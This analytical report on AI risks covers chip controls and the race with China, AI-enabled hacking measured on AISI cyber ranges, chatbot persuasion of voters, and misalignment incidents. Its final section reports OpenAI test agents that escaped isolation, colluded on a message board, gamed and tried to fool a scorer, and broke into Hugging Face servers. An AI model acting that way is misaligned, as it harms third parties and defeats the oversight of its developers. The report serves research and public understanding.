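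The strength of the argument from competition depends partly on the size of the American lead. If the gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks is a fair guide, the extra year or two that Amodei wants would more than use it up. He therefore combines pacing with restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China and stronger protection against model theft, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. Those restrictions might preserve the lead, but they make a deal with China harder to reach. China's Global Times called his proposal an attempt to curb the country's AI development and exclude it from global governance. That reaction is better evidence that China will reject terms designed to keep it behind than that it will reject any deal, although supporters of the race can cite it as proof that China will never agree.

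The administration's actions have been less absolute than the president's posts. Amodei's November essay mentions a hotline between Washington and Beijing for reporting AI incidents, and a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which advocates industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The administration therefore seems to object mainly to binding and international limits.

Trump denies the Alan Turing Institute's first premise, having called concerns about AI a "hoax". His position on the second is less clear, because a government that expects no trouble from existing systems has little need for an incident hotline. He rejects the conclusion that rules should bind developers. He also thinks the serious harm would come from building AI too slowly, the reverse of the institute's unstated premise about delay.

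### The questions that divide them

Little of the disagreement is about how much harm AI has done so far. Amodei says that the Hugging Face break-in caused minimal economic damage, and the security specialists ITPro interviewed also describe current dangers in fairly ordinary terms, such as faster discovery of software flaws and poor controls on what agents can reach. They disagree about how far to extrapolate. Mark Molyneux of the data protection company Commvault points out that an AI agent cannot simply decide to launch a nuclear weapon, because physical barriers stand between an instruction and its execution. This is a good reply to the wilder stories but a weaker one to Amodei's botnet, which would need no physical access to anything.

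Coxon estimates that people could lose control of AI by the "end of the decade", while Kapoor and colleagues argue that researchers should first measure progress better. The timing affects which remedies are practical. Treaties and institutional reforms usually take years, so if Coxon is right, they may arrive too late, and emergency measures by a few companies and governments would matter most. If control is secure for decades, a life sentence for automated AI research looks extreme and building resilience looks sensible.

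The third question is whether engineers can keep very advanced systems under control, and the answer affects diplomacy as well as technology. Suppose a country gains 10 points if it builds superintelligence first and keeps control of it, and loses 10 if its rival does. Each country loses 100 if the builder loses control, and scores 0 if neither builds it. The figures are invented, and the table gives one country's average result.

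| Chance that the builder keeps control | It builds first | Its rival builds first | Neither builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | +4.5 | −14.5 | 0 |
| 50% | −45 | −55 | 0 |

At 95 per cent, each country wants to build even if the other holds back, so a treaty would need penalties strong enough to deter them. At 50 per cent, both are better off if neither builds, and each would build only if it expected the other to. A treaty would then depend mostly on inspections good enough to reassure each side that the other isn't building. With these numbers, the incentives switch at about 91 per cent.

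Browne's claim that every government should be able to agree on a ban therefore holds only if they all share his pessimism about controlling AI. Evidence that AI is hard to control would do more to bring about a treaty than appeals to common interest, provided both Washington and Beijing believed it.

The last disagreement is over whether rules should be legally binding. The Turing wants binding rules, and ControlAI would rely on criminal law. Amodei wants legislation too, but argues that companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime, because laws take time and AI is moving fast. The White House prefers to encourage companies. Anthropic's conduct in September is a fair test of the voluntary approach. That month, it promised to let evaluators work inside the company, and the press reported that it had decided to withhold its latest model from the AI Security Institute. Both decisions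 were lawful, and the company was free to reverse either one.

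## Does AI give cyberattackers the advantage?

The Turing's report says that advanced AI is changing the speed and economics of cyber operations, and there is good evidence for this. The change doesn't necessarily favour attackers, because defenders can use the same models. So far, the effect seems to depend on who is defending. Organisations with old and badly maintained systems are probably worse off already. There is less evidence about well-run organisations, and it is mixed.

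### Why cheap attempts matter

An intruder has to find a weakness in a computer system and work out how to use it, and usually has to chain several weaknesses together to get from the first system to the target. Until recently, skilled people did most of this work, and their time was the main cost. An AI agent can now read code, run ordinary security tools, examine the results and adjust its next attempt, and the attacker pays only for the computing.

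If each attempt to break into a company has a 1 per cent chance of success, a team that needs two weeks per attempt would wait nearly four years, on average, for a success. An attacker running 100 agents at once, each against a different company, has a 63 per cent chance of getting into at least one company in the time one attempt takes. This assumes the attempts are independent. If the companies all run the same software, the attacker is more likely to fail everywhere, but also more likely to get into dozens of companies at once.

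### What the AI Security Institute has measured

AISI uses two kinds of test. The simpler kind consists of short, self-contained hacking problems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* rates each problem by how long a human expert would need to solve it, then estimates the length of problem that a model can solve 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, the estimate was 16 minutes.

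In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, which multiplies it by about 2.8 in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which multiplies it by almost 6. Two models from the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, performed well above even the faster trend.

AISI could not tell whether those two had started a new trend, partly because it was running out of hard problems. Its longest would take an expert 12 hours, only six would take 8 hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. The human times are also rough, since AISI timed experts on just over a third of the problems and relied on estimates for the rest. But other groups get similar results. AISI cites METR's doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks, and The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety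 researchers find* reports the research firm Lyptus's figure of 5.7 months for hacking tasks since 2024. These figures describe past progress, and a model that can solve problems that take experts twice as long does not necessarily do twice the damage.

The second kind of test is the cyber range, a simulated computer network on which an agent has to carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, and a later version of the model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. This range was fairly easy in some ways, because its designers had planted a route for the attacker to find and nobody was defending the network.

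### The Zero Energy result

AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of British intelligence that advises the country on computer security, helped review its defences. AISI did not plant a route for the agent to find. The testers told the agent only that it had to take administrative control of the research part of the network.

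OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardened cyber range in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). Both Astra models ran experiments on unfamiliar systems and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

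The conditions of the test matter a great deal to what it means for real networks.

| Condition | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| AISI switched off the models' safeguards | The public versions refuse many requests for help with attacks |
| A setup error let the models reach internal systems from the start | They did not have to break in from outside, although they had no passwords |
| The network had automated protection but no security staff | Nobody could notice an intruder and respond during a run of 15 hours |
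| One Windows security feature was off, and the software updates dated from before September 2026 | Some of the openings might not exist on an up-to-date network |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old equipment | Most companies differ, and the differences could help either side |

The missing security staff are probably the most important of these. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, separately compared GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scored 100 per cent on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and Sol scored 85. On avoiding detection, they scored 52 and 51. Astra was therefore much better at getting through defences but hardly any better at avoiding detection, and Zero Energy tested only the first skill.

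Irregular also concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but had not successfully attacked "fully hardened targets". This looks inconsistent with AISI's description of Zero Energy as hardened, most likely because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and Irregular's toughest targets were tougher than Zero Energy.

Other considerations make the result look worse for defenders. AISI expects that the model would perform better with improved software around it, a bigger budget or a human guide. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, and perhaps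 likely, that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. Models have already got into a few real systems that nobody asked them to attack, so their skill carries over from simulations to some extent.

### What a hundred attempts would cost

A hundred attempts would cost $16,800 at $168 each, or $42,900 with GPT-6 Astra. A criminal gang could afford either sum, and a government could do so easily.

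The figure is only a rough estimate of the computing bill. It is a multiple of a median, so a few very long runs could push the true total well above it. It also leaves out other things a real attacker would need, such as a way into the network, people to choose targets and use what the agent finds, and a way to avoid being caught.

The largest omission is the cost of failed attempts. Every completed Astra run on Zero Energy succeeded, but not every real attempt would. If one attempt in 100 worked, the computing cost of each success would be $16,800, and if one in 1,000 worked, $168,000. A gang that expected a large ransom might still pay $168,000. The sum would hardly matter to a state that wanted a particular ministry's files, although it could not keep attacking the same ministry indefinitely without being noticed.

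The attacker would also need to get help from a model. OpenAI reports that in tests where people used tricks to get help with attacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, ten attempts would have about a 59 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. But a whole attack needs many answers, and OpenAI also monitors accounts that it considers risky. Such safeguards therefore make misuse harder and riskier for attackers, but not impossible. They are much less effective once a comparable model is free to download.

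### How long the lead over open-weight models lasts

The estimate of four to seven months comes from two comparisons in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On the short problems, the open-weight GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from the previous November. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it has few ranges.

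If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, that lag means the best closed models can handle tasks roughly two to three times as long as the best open ones can. This is a real but temporary advantage. Open models are also cheaper. A full-length run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, which got less far. Safeguards hardly hindered the testers.

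Haigh, who puts the lag at four to six months, expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. He may be right, but AISI warned that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps of spring 2026. In July, a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, then the next open-weight contender, still trailed the leading American closed models. Defenders would be unwise to rely on a longer delay, since they lose little by preparing too early.

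### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

On 26 November 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays the British state pension and most working-age benefits, detected an attempt to get into its systems and took its online services down as a precaution. Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, came back online the following week, and the state pension and child maintenance platforms followed, according to LBC's *State pensions and child maintenance back online after cyber attack on DWP*. Regular payments continued throughout. On 2 December DWP said that there was no evidence of customer data loss but that it was still investigating.

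The government says the attackers used AI, but has published little evidence for this. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the "speed and nature of the activity" indicated AI tools, and later in the same answer said he was confirming their use. His office was more cautious, saying that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" AI. Martin (2026) notes in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that Burnham did not say whether AI had helped human hackers or an AI agent had carried out the attack on its own. Ministers have not named a suspect, the tools or the agency that made the assessment.

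Speed alone is fairly weak evidence, because criminals have used fast automated tools for decades. Officials may be withholding better evidence during an investigation. For now, the attack is a plausible example of AI-enabled hacking but a poor basis for conclusions about what AI can do. It does show that an attack can disrupt the defender's work even if the attacker gets nothing, since most of the visible disruption came from the department's own precautions.

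### What the NCSC has seen

The NCSC's observations cover many more incidents. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that software companies were finding and fixing flaws at a rapidly rising rate, but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in attacks that exploit them. Later that month, the NCSC described a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Some of these caused downtime or gave attackers a foothold, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The attackers used old weaknesses, and their tools did only what an ordinary attacker could do. The attacks differed from ordinary ones in speed, persistence and cost, which is almost exactly what the Turing Institute claims.

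AI-assisted attacks could rise without a rise in total attacks, because existing criminals may have changed tools. The total number of serious incidents over time would be the best check, but the published counts are hard to compare. In the year to 31 August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports, gave support in 337 cases and classed 80 as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The previous annual review counted 204 nationally significant incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK CNI, NCSC Warns*.

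Taken at face value, these numbers fell by 61 per cent while hacking models improved enormously. But in April 2026, nearly eight months into the same reporting year, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said the agency was still handling about four such incidents a week, according to The Straits Times' *UK must brace itself for rise in state-backed cyberattacks, security chief says*. At that rate, the total since September would already have passed 130. Either the NCSC changed how it classifies incidents or Horne was quoting an average from an earlier period. The fall to 80 is therefore not reassuring, and the counts stop just before the rise that the NCSC reported in the autumn.

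None of the AI use that the NCSC saw in real attacks made a new class of attack possible, according to *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*, a summary by the technology trade body techUK. Most successful attackers still relied on familiar weaknesses, and even some state-backed ones got in through flaws for which an update already existed. The NCSC considers it "highly likely" (about 80 to 90 per cent on the intelligence scale) that AI-powered malware will feature in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028. Even a small attack would fulfil that forecast, so it indicates little about the likely damage.

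### The defenders' case

Defenders have some natural advantages. They can search their own code openly, with full access and expert help, and fix what they find before anyone else sees it. The British government has tried this on a fairly large scale.

In weekly events that the government reported on in June, staff used frontier models to search public code from nine departments. They made 407 findings, some of them critical, for £13,000 in computing costs, or about £32 each, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*. Agents produced possible flaws faster than people could check them, so the constraint was expert time, which the £13,000 does not include.

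By October the government had reported that two pilots helped it find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). *1.300 de breșe de securitate, identificate cu ajutorul AI* (Moise, 2026) cites parliamentary documents for the exact total of 1,352 vulnerabilities, found in 548 collections of code from 18 departments. One flaw could have let an outsider run malicious code on a government service. CNA's *UK says AI trial found more than 1,300 security flaws* reports that a government spokesperson told Reuters staff had fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the flaws. The government is spending another £24 million to expand the work.

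This is encouraging, but the total counts "potential" flaws and presumably includes many that no attacker could have used. Searching code also doesn't protect against stolen passwords or forgotten servers. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found a different kind of problem when it used frontier models to test its own research platform. One model found that an ordinary user could reach other people's data by chaining five steps, and the search cost less than £150. AISI thinks a routine review would probably have missed the problem.

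Sceptics doubt that the newest models changed as much as their makers say. Anthropic called Mythos Preview a leap in both finding flaws and building exploits, which are working methods for using those flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) finds strong support for the claim about exploits. On an index of about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploits, the model was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months).

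The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record in May 2026 was 262 per cent above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had just offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for vulnerabilities, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with similar funding. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily audited software library that volunteers and AI tools had already searched, it found one minor flaw. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI still concludes that the abilities "aren't just 'hype'" and that wide access to them would force everyone to fix flaws much faster.

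A jump in exploits helps attackers, who must both find flaws and exploit them, but it also helps defenders. A working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real, which saves defenders some of the checking that slowed the government's teams. The curl case is more encouraging for defenders, because if repeated searching leaves good code with few flaws, those who keep searching may eventually get ahead of attackers.

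### What would show which side gains

AI can help both attackers and defenders without changing the outcome much. In an invented example, a network has 40 serious flaws. Before AI, its owners fix 70 per cent of them, leaving 12, and an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of finding each one. With AI, they fix 95 per cent, leaving 2, but the attacker's chance of finding each rises to 50 per cent. The attacker's chance of finding at least one flaw only rises from 72 to 75 per cent. If the owners fix only 80 per cent with AI, however, 8 flaws remain and the attacker will almost certainly find one. AI can therefore put a slow organisation at much greater risk even when it barely changes the risk to a fast one.

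The NCSC expects this kind of divide, with well-resourced organisations gaining most from AI and those with old technology becoming more attractive targets. Haigh wants organisations to fix flaws within hours instead of days, and to disconnect old systems that they cannot update or monitor. He admits that none of this advice is new, and many organisations have ignored it for years. The government is also building Cyber Shield, a national system of automated defence, but techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* describes it as a five-year programme. At current rates, open-weight models would match today's best closed ones long before Cyber Shield is complete.

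Better evidence on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage would not be hard to collect. AISI plans to run the next version of Zero Energy from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside, and says it will add active defences to its tests. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders. If models still succeed every time against a competent security team, the case for an attacker's advantage will be much stronger. Outside the laboratory, the most useful figures would be how soon attackers first use a flaw after it is discovered, compared with how long organisations take to fix it. The NCSC could also publish several years of incident counts using the same definition throughout.

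The government could run the cheapest test itself by searching the same 548 collections of code again with each new model. If the number of serious new flaws falls quickly, as it seems to have done with curl, defenders are running out of serious flaws to find. If every stronger model finds hundreds more, attackers with the same model will find them too, and the advantage will go to whichever side gets each new model first.

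## How far AI can destabilise democracies

According to Qazinform, the Turing's warning about democracy is that future AI systems could run increasingly personalised influence campaigns. The 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) also put false information among the five most severe AI risks. In experiments, chatbots already change people's political views more than skilled human persuaders do. But personalisation adds little to the effect, and it is much less clear that anyone could get enough voters talking to chatbots to swing an election.

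Persuading voters one by one is only one way AI could harm a democracy. *How AI Threatens Democracy* (Kreps and Kriner, 2023) warned that it could also flood the media, the internet and even personal correspondence, confusing officials as well as voters. The resulting mistrust is a third danger, because people who expect fakes may stop believing true information. Researchers have measured persuasion far better than the other two dangers.

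### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest experiments, published in Science in late 2025, come from AISI and several universities. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had British adults discuss one of 707 political positions with one of 19 AI models, which was told to argue for it. Over 76,000 people took part, according to AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation and found an average effect of 9.4 points. Some changes to the models raised the effect much more than others.

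| Change | Added effect |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information about the participant | 0.4 points |
| Training with ten times the computing power (estimated from the trend) | 1.6 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open-weight models) | 2.3 points |
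| Using a newer version of GPT-4o, of the same size but with different post-training | 3.5 points |

Post-training is further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from its main body of text. It matters for security because it is fairly cheap. Picking the best draft reply raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, which matched a much larger OpenAI model from August 2024. A propagandist could therefore build a persuasive model without relying on a company that might refuse to help.

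The Turing's warning stresses personalisation, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that it added little. Their accepted manuscript gives the effect without personal information as 8.5 points, so the added 0.4 is an improvement of about 5 per cent. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. However, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, write that most scholars agree that tailoring is powerful.

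Knowing a voter's age and party may add little partly because a chatbot can already respond to the voter's objections during the conversation. The AISI experiments also gave the models only a short profile and the participant's stated views. A system with years of somebody's private messages might do better, but none of these studies tested that.

The models were most persuasive when they filled a conversation with factual claims, but those claims became less reliable as their number grew. The fact-checking system rated 81 per cent of all claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, it rated 62 per cent as accurate when the researchers told the model to concentrate on information, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product, because telling a model to invent facts did not make it significantly more persuasive. AISI suggests that a model may run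 out of good facts and start using worse ones.

### Votes, and human competition

People may be more willing to change their minds about a policy than about a candidate. Before the 2024 US presidential election, David Rand and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans and randomly assigned each to a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). The team ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

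Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved almost 4 points towards her, while voters in Canada and Poland moved by about 10, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. The Spokesman-Review reports that roughly 1 in 10 Canadians and Poles, and 1 in 25 Americans, switched to supporting the chatbot's candidate. About a third of the shift remained when the researchers contacted participants again weeks later, according to PsyPost. In all three countries, the chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts. All the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which may have made them warier than in ordinary life, or more attentive.

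*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by part of the AISI team, returned to policies and tested whether skilled people could persuade as well as AI. Participants chatted with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinion 4.6 points more than they did.

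Coaching the debaters, which included practice against the AI that had beaten them, did not close the gap. But when the researchers limited the AI to messages about as short and slow as the debaters' own, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. This is good evidence that the AI is more persuasive because it says more, not because it has any special insight into people. It also suggests that a platform could weaken a persuasive chatbot by capping the length and speed of its messages, if the platform knew it was a chatbot.

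When the researchers contacted participants again after a median of 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect, initially 7.3 points, was no longer detectable.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots were only about as persuasive as a video of a human advocate or a real campaign advertisement. The study used older models and gave them instructions, based on training materials for canvassers, that emphasised listening and building rapport. In the AISI experiments, instructions of that kind worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive, so the study probably underestimated how persuasive chatbots can be. But for campaigns, advertisements are a more useful comparison than world champion debaters, because campaigns use them far more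 often.

### From a conversation to an election result

Suppose a country has a million voters and two candidates, and one campaign gets 10 per cent of voters to talk to its chatbot. If 1 in 25 of them switches, as in the American experiment, 4,000 people change their preference. If a third of those still prefer the new candidate on polling day, about 1,330 votes have moved. Each vote taken directly from the rival changes the gap by two, so the margin moves by 0.27 percentage points.

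| Voters reached | Share who switch | Votes moved on polling day | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 25 | 130 | 0.03 points |
| 10% | 1 in 25 | 1,330 | 0.27 points |
| 10% | 1 in 10 | 3,330 | 0.67 points |
| 50% | 1 in 10 | 16,700 | 3.3 points |

The reach figures are invented, and the table overstates the chatbot's effect in some ways. Many of the people who agreed to talk would already support the candidate, and the rival would presumably have a chatbot too. The table could also understate the effect, because a conversation on the eve of the vote would have little time to wear off. If the effect didn't fade at all, the second row would be 4,000 votes and 0.8 points, enough to decide a very close race.

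The number of voters the chatbot reaches matters far more here than personalisation. Personalisation that made the chatbot 5 per cent more effective would raise the total from 1,330 votes to about 1,400, whereas reaching twice as many voters would double the total.

### The dispute over reach

Sceptics such as the researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argue that reach, not content, limits propaganda. Persuasive text was never very scarce, and most people pay little attention to politics. The experiments paid people to hold conversations that most voters would never start. Hackenburg and colleagues accept much of this. They note that pieces of digital content differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, and that the conversations, which had a median length of 14 minutes, are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

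Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, including the cost of getting voters' attention, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. However, they found the ordinary methods much easier to expand. They concluded in 2025 that chatbots were probably not yet a substantial threat to democratic societies, but that the risk would grow as more people used them.

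One reply to the sceptics is that AI can reach voters who never choose to talk to a political chatbot, through the online communities they already use. UBC News' *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026) summarises a policy paper in *Science* about coordinated groups of AI personas that join these communities, adapt to the responses they get and keep up a consistent story across thousands of accounts. A single operator could test millions of variations of a message and create the impression that ordinary people already agree with it.

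Full-scale swarms remain theoretical and would have to get past platforms' checks for fake accounts. They might also undermine themselves. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, expects people to trust unknown voices on social media less, which would help celebrities and make it harder for real grassroots campaigns to be heard.

Everyday chatbot use is a stronger reply because hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. In the invented country, a chatbot that half of all voters used would move 1,000 votes if it changed the mind of 1 user in 500. That is close to the 1,330 votes from the campaign chatbot, and the company would not have to pay for anyone's attention. Users also come back, so repeated conversations might sustain an effect that would otherwise fade, although researchers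 have not yet tested this properly.

Such a slant can arise without anyone intending it. ERR's *LSE uuring*, an Estonian report from August 2026, describes an academic article arguing that a chatbot that explains a policy to a citizen helps form the citizen's view from the start. The article calls this an autonomy paradox, because the same tool improves people's access to information and makes it harder for them to tell which opinions are their own. ERR adds that new European Union rules require AI systems to tell users that they are talking to an AI. Disclosure is worthwhile because it is honest, but it may not make people harder to persuade. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot that said it was an AI was just as persuasive as one that claimed to be human.

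The companies that run popular chatbots could have more influence than any campaign that uses them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that such a company could tilt a contest by deciding which positions its models will argue for, even if both sides had equal access to them. The Turing's five threats leave out the concentration of power, an omission that matters here too.

### Flooding and mistrust

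The sceptics' argument applies even more strongly to flooding. If the number of false articles doubles, people do not spend twice as long reading them. Flooding should work best against readers who have to deal with everything they receive, such as an official who counts letters from the public. AI developers are in a similar position when they collect training data from the web. According to UBC News, monitoring groups report that pro-Kremlin networks are publishing large amounts of material to contaminate this data. If that works, the propaganda could reach people through a chatbot they trust, even if they would never visit a propaganda site.

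Mistrust can do harm even if no fake ever fools anyone. Suppose that voters cannot tell real recordings from fake ones and believe that half of all political recordings are fake. They should then give a genuine recording of a minister taking a bribe only about even odds of being real, and the minister can easily claim that it is fake. The 2026 experiments suggest that people are poor at judging truthfulness. The share of a persuader's information that was inaccurate barely correlated with whether participants felt that it had lied (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Frequent warnings about AI fakes, including those from national institutes, could make the problem worse if they lead people to doubt everything equally.

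### What has happened in elections

In a report ahead of the 2024 British general election, the Turing's security research centre found AI interference in only 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023, according to TechInformed. After more than 2 billion people had voted that year, Sam Stockwell, the lead author of a later study, told DIGIT that people should be reassured by the lack of evidence that AI had changed a result. The institute's 2026 warning is consistent with his view because it is about what future systems could do, but no proven case of AI changing an election result supports it.

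The evidence had changed only a little by late 2025. AISI saw little evidence that anyone was using conversational AI to persuade people maliciously at scale. Leyton-Brown said that deepfakes and fabricated news outlets had influenced election debates in the United States, Taiwan, Indonesia and India, which is a weaker claim than saying they had influenced the results.

In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues cited reports that election campaigns and covert influence operations were now using AI to chat by text with voters and other people. Their sources include a case study by the company Convos of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election and Anthropic's September report on misuse of its models. These sources suggest that AI is being used this way, but they don't show that it works, and a company that publishes a case study usually wants to look effective. Still, this is a real change from a year earlier,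 because live conversation worked best in the AISI experiments.

The Carnegie Endowment's *AI and Democracy* (2026), written in January before the year's elections in Bangladesh, Colombia, Brazil, the United States and elsewhere, called AI's political effects uncertain. Repeating the Turing's 2024 count for those elections would be a sensible first step, though it would measure only how often people used AI, not how much difference it made.

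### Why this risk is the hardest to measure

The effect of an AI influence campaign on an election is hard to measure. Voters it persuades sincerely hold their new opinions and may not know where they got them. Ballots are secret, many other things affect the result, and nobody can rerun the election without the AI. A successful cyberattack usually leaves clearer evidence, such as a stolen file or a broken system. Meaningful human control is also hard to measure, but an organisation can at least test it by giving staff some bad AI advice and seeing whether they catch it.

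The likely effects are also small compared with the errors in the usual measurements. In a large country, even a perfectly random poll would need about half a million respondents to measure the gap between two candidates to within 0.27 points, the change in the earlier example. Even then, the poll would not show what caused the change. Effects on trust are even harder to measure, because trust changes over years and for many reasons unrelated to AI.

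In 2024, Stockwell proposed giving researchers better access to social media data so that they could at least see who encountered a campaign. Chatbot conversations are more private than posts, and the companies hold the records, so independent researchers would need access to those too. Even then, they would know whom a campaign reached but have to guess how it affected them. The cleanest experiment would be to change how a popular chatbot answers political questions for a random half of its users before an election and then compare how the two halves voted, but that would itself be an attempt to influence the election.

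## What incidents and tests show about misalignment

Misbehaviour by an AI agent is easier to study than political persuasion, because the developer usually has a log of the agent's actions and written reasoning. The logs from 2026 support the Turing Institute's claim that existing systems already pose behavioural risks. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organisations that nobody had asked them to attack. It is harder to tell from the logs why they did it, which matters because different faults need different remedies.

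People often use "misalignment" for several kinds of behaviour that are worth keeping apart.

- Recklessness: an agent pursues its task without enough regard for the harm it may do.
- Rule-bending: an agent recognises a limit and breaks it anyway, or interprets it to suit the task.
- Concealment: an agent hides or misreports what it has done.

There is strong evidence for recklessness and rule-bending. The evidence for concealment is thinner and comes mostly from OpenAI's models. None of the incidents shows an AI system pursuing a long-term plan of its own.

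### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had set its agents problems from ExploitGym, a hacking test. Each problem required an agent to exploit a flaw in a particular program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of secret text that proves success. Most of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI intended them to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems, and some may have no known solution.

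Agents that were stuck found a way to leave each other messages on a shared internal server, and then to reach the internet. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarises an inquiry by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had worked out how to get the flags without solving the problems. But some had read the published paper about the test and reasoned that the automatic scorer might reject a flag obtained by cheating, so they spent days trying to fool it. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the scorer worked.

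They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. None of this could have improved their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they were worried about.

OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. One of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders of the security response in July did not know how significant this was. On 4 July the agents overloaded the server and crashed it. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the tests. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI staff to make the connection the next day, and the company went public on 21 July.

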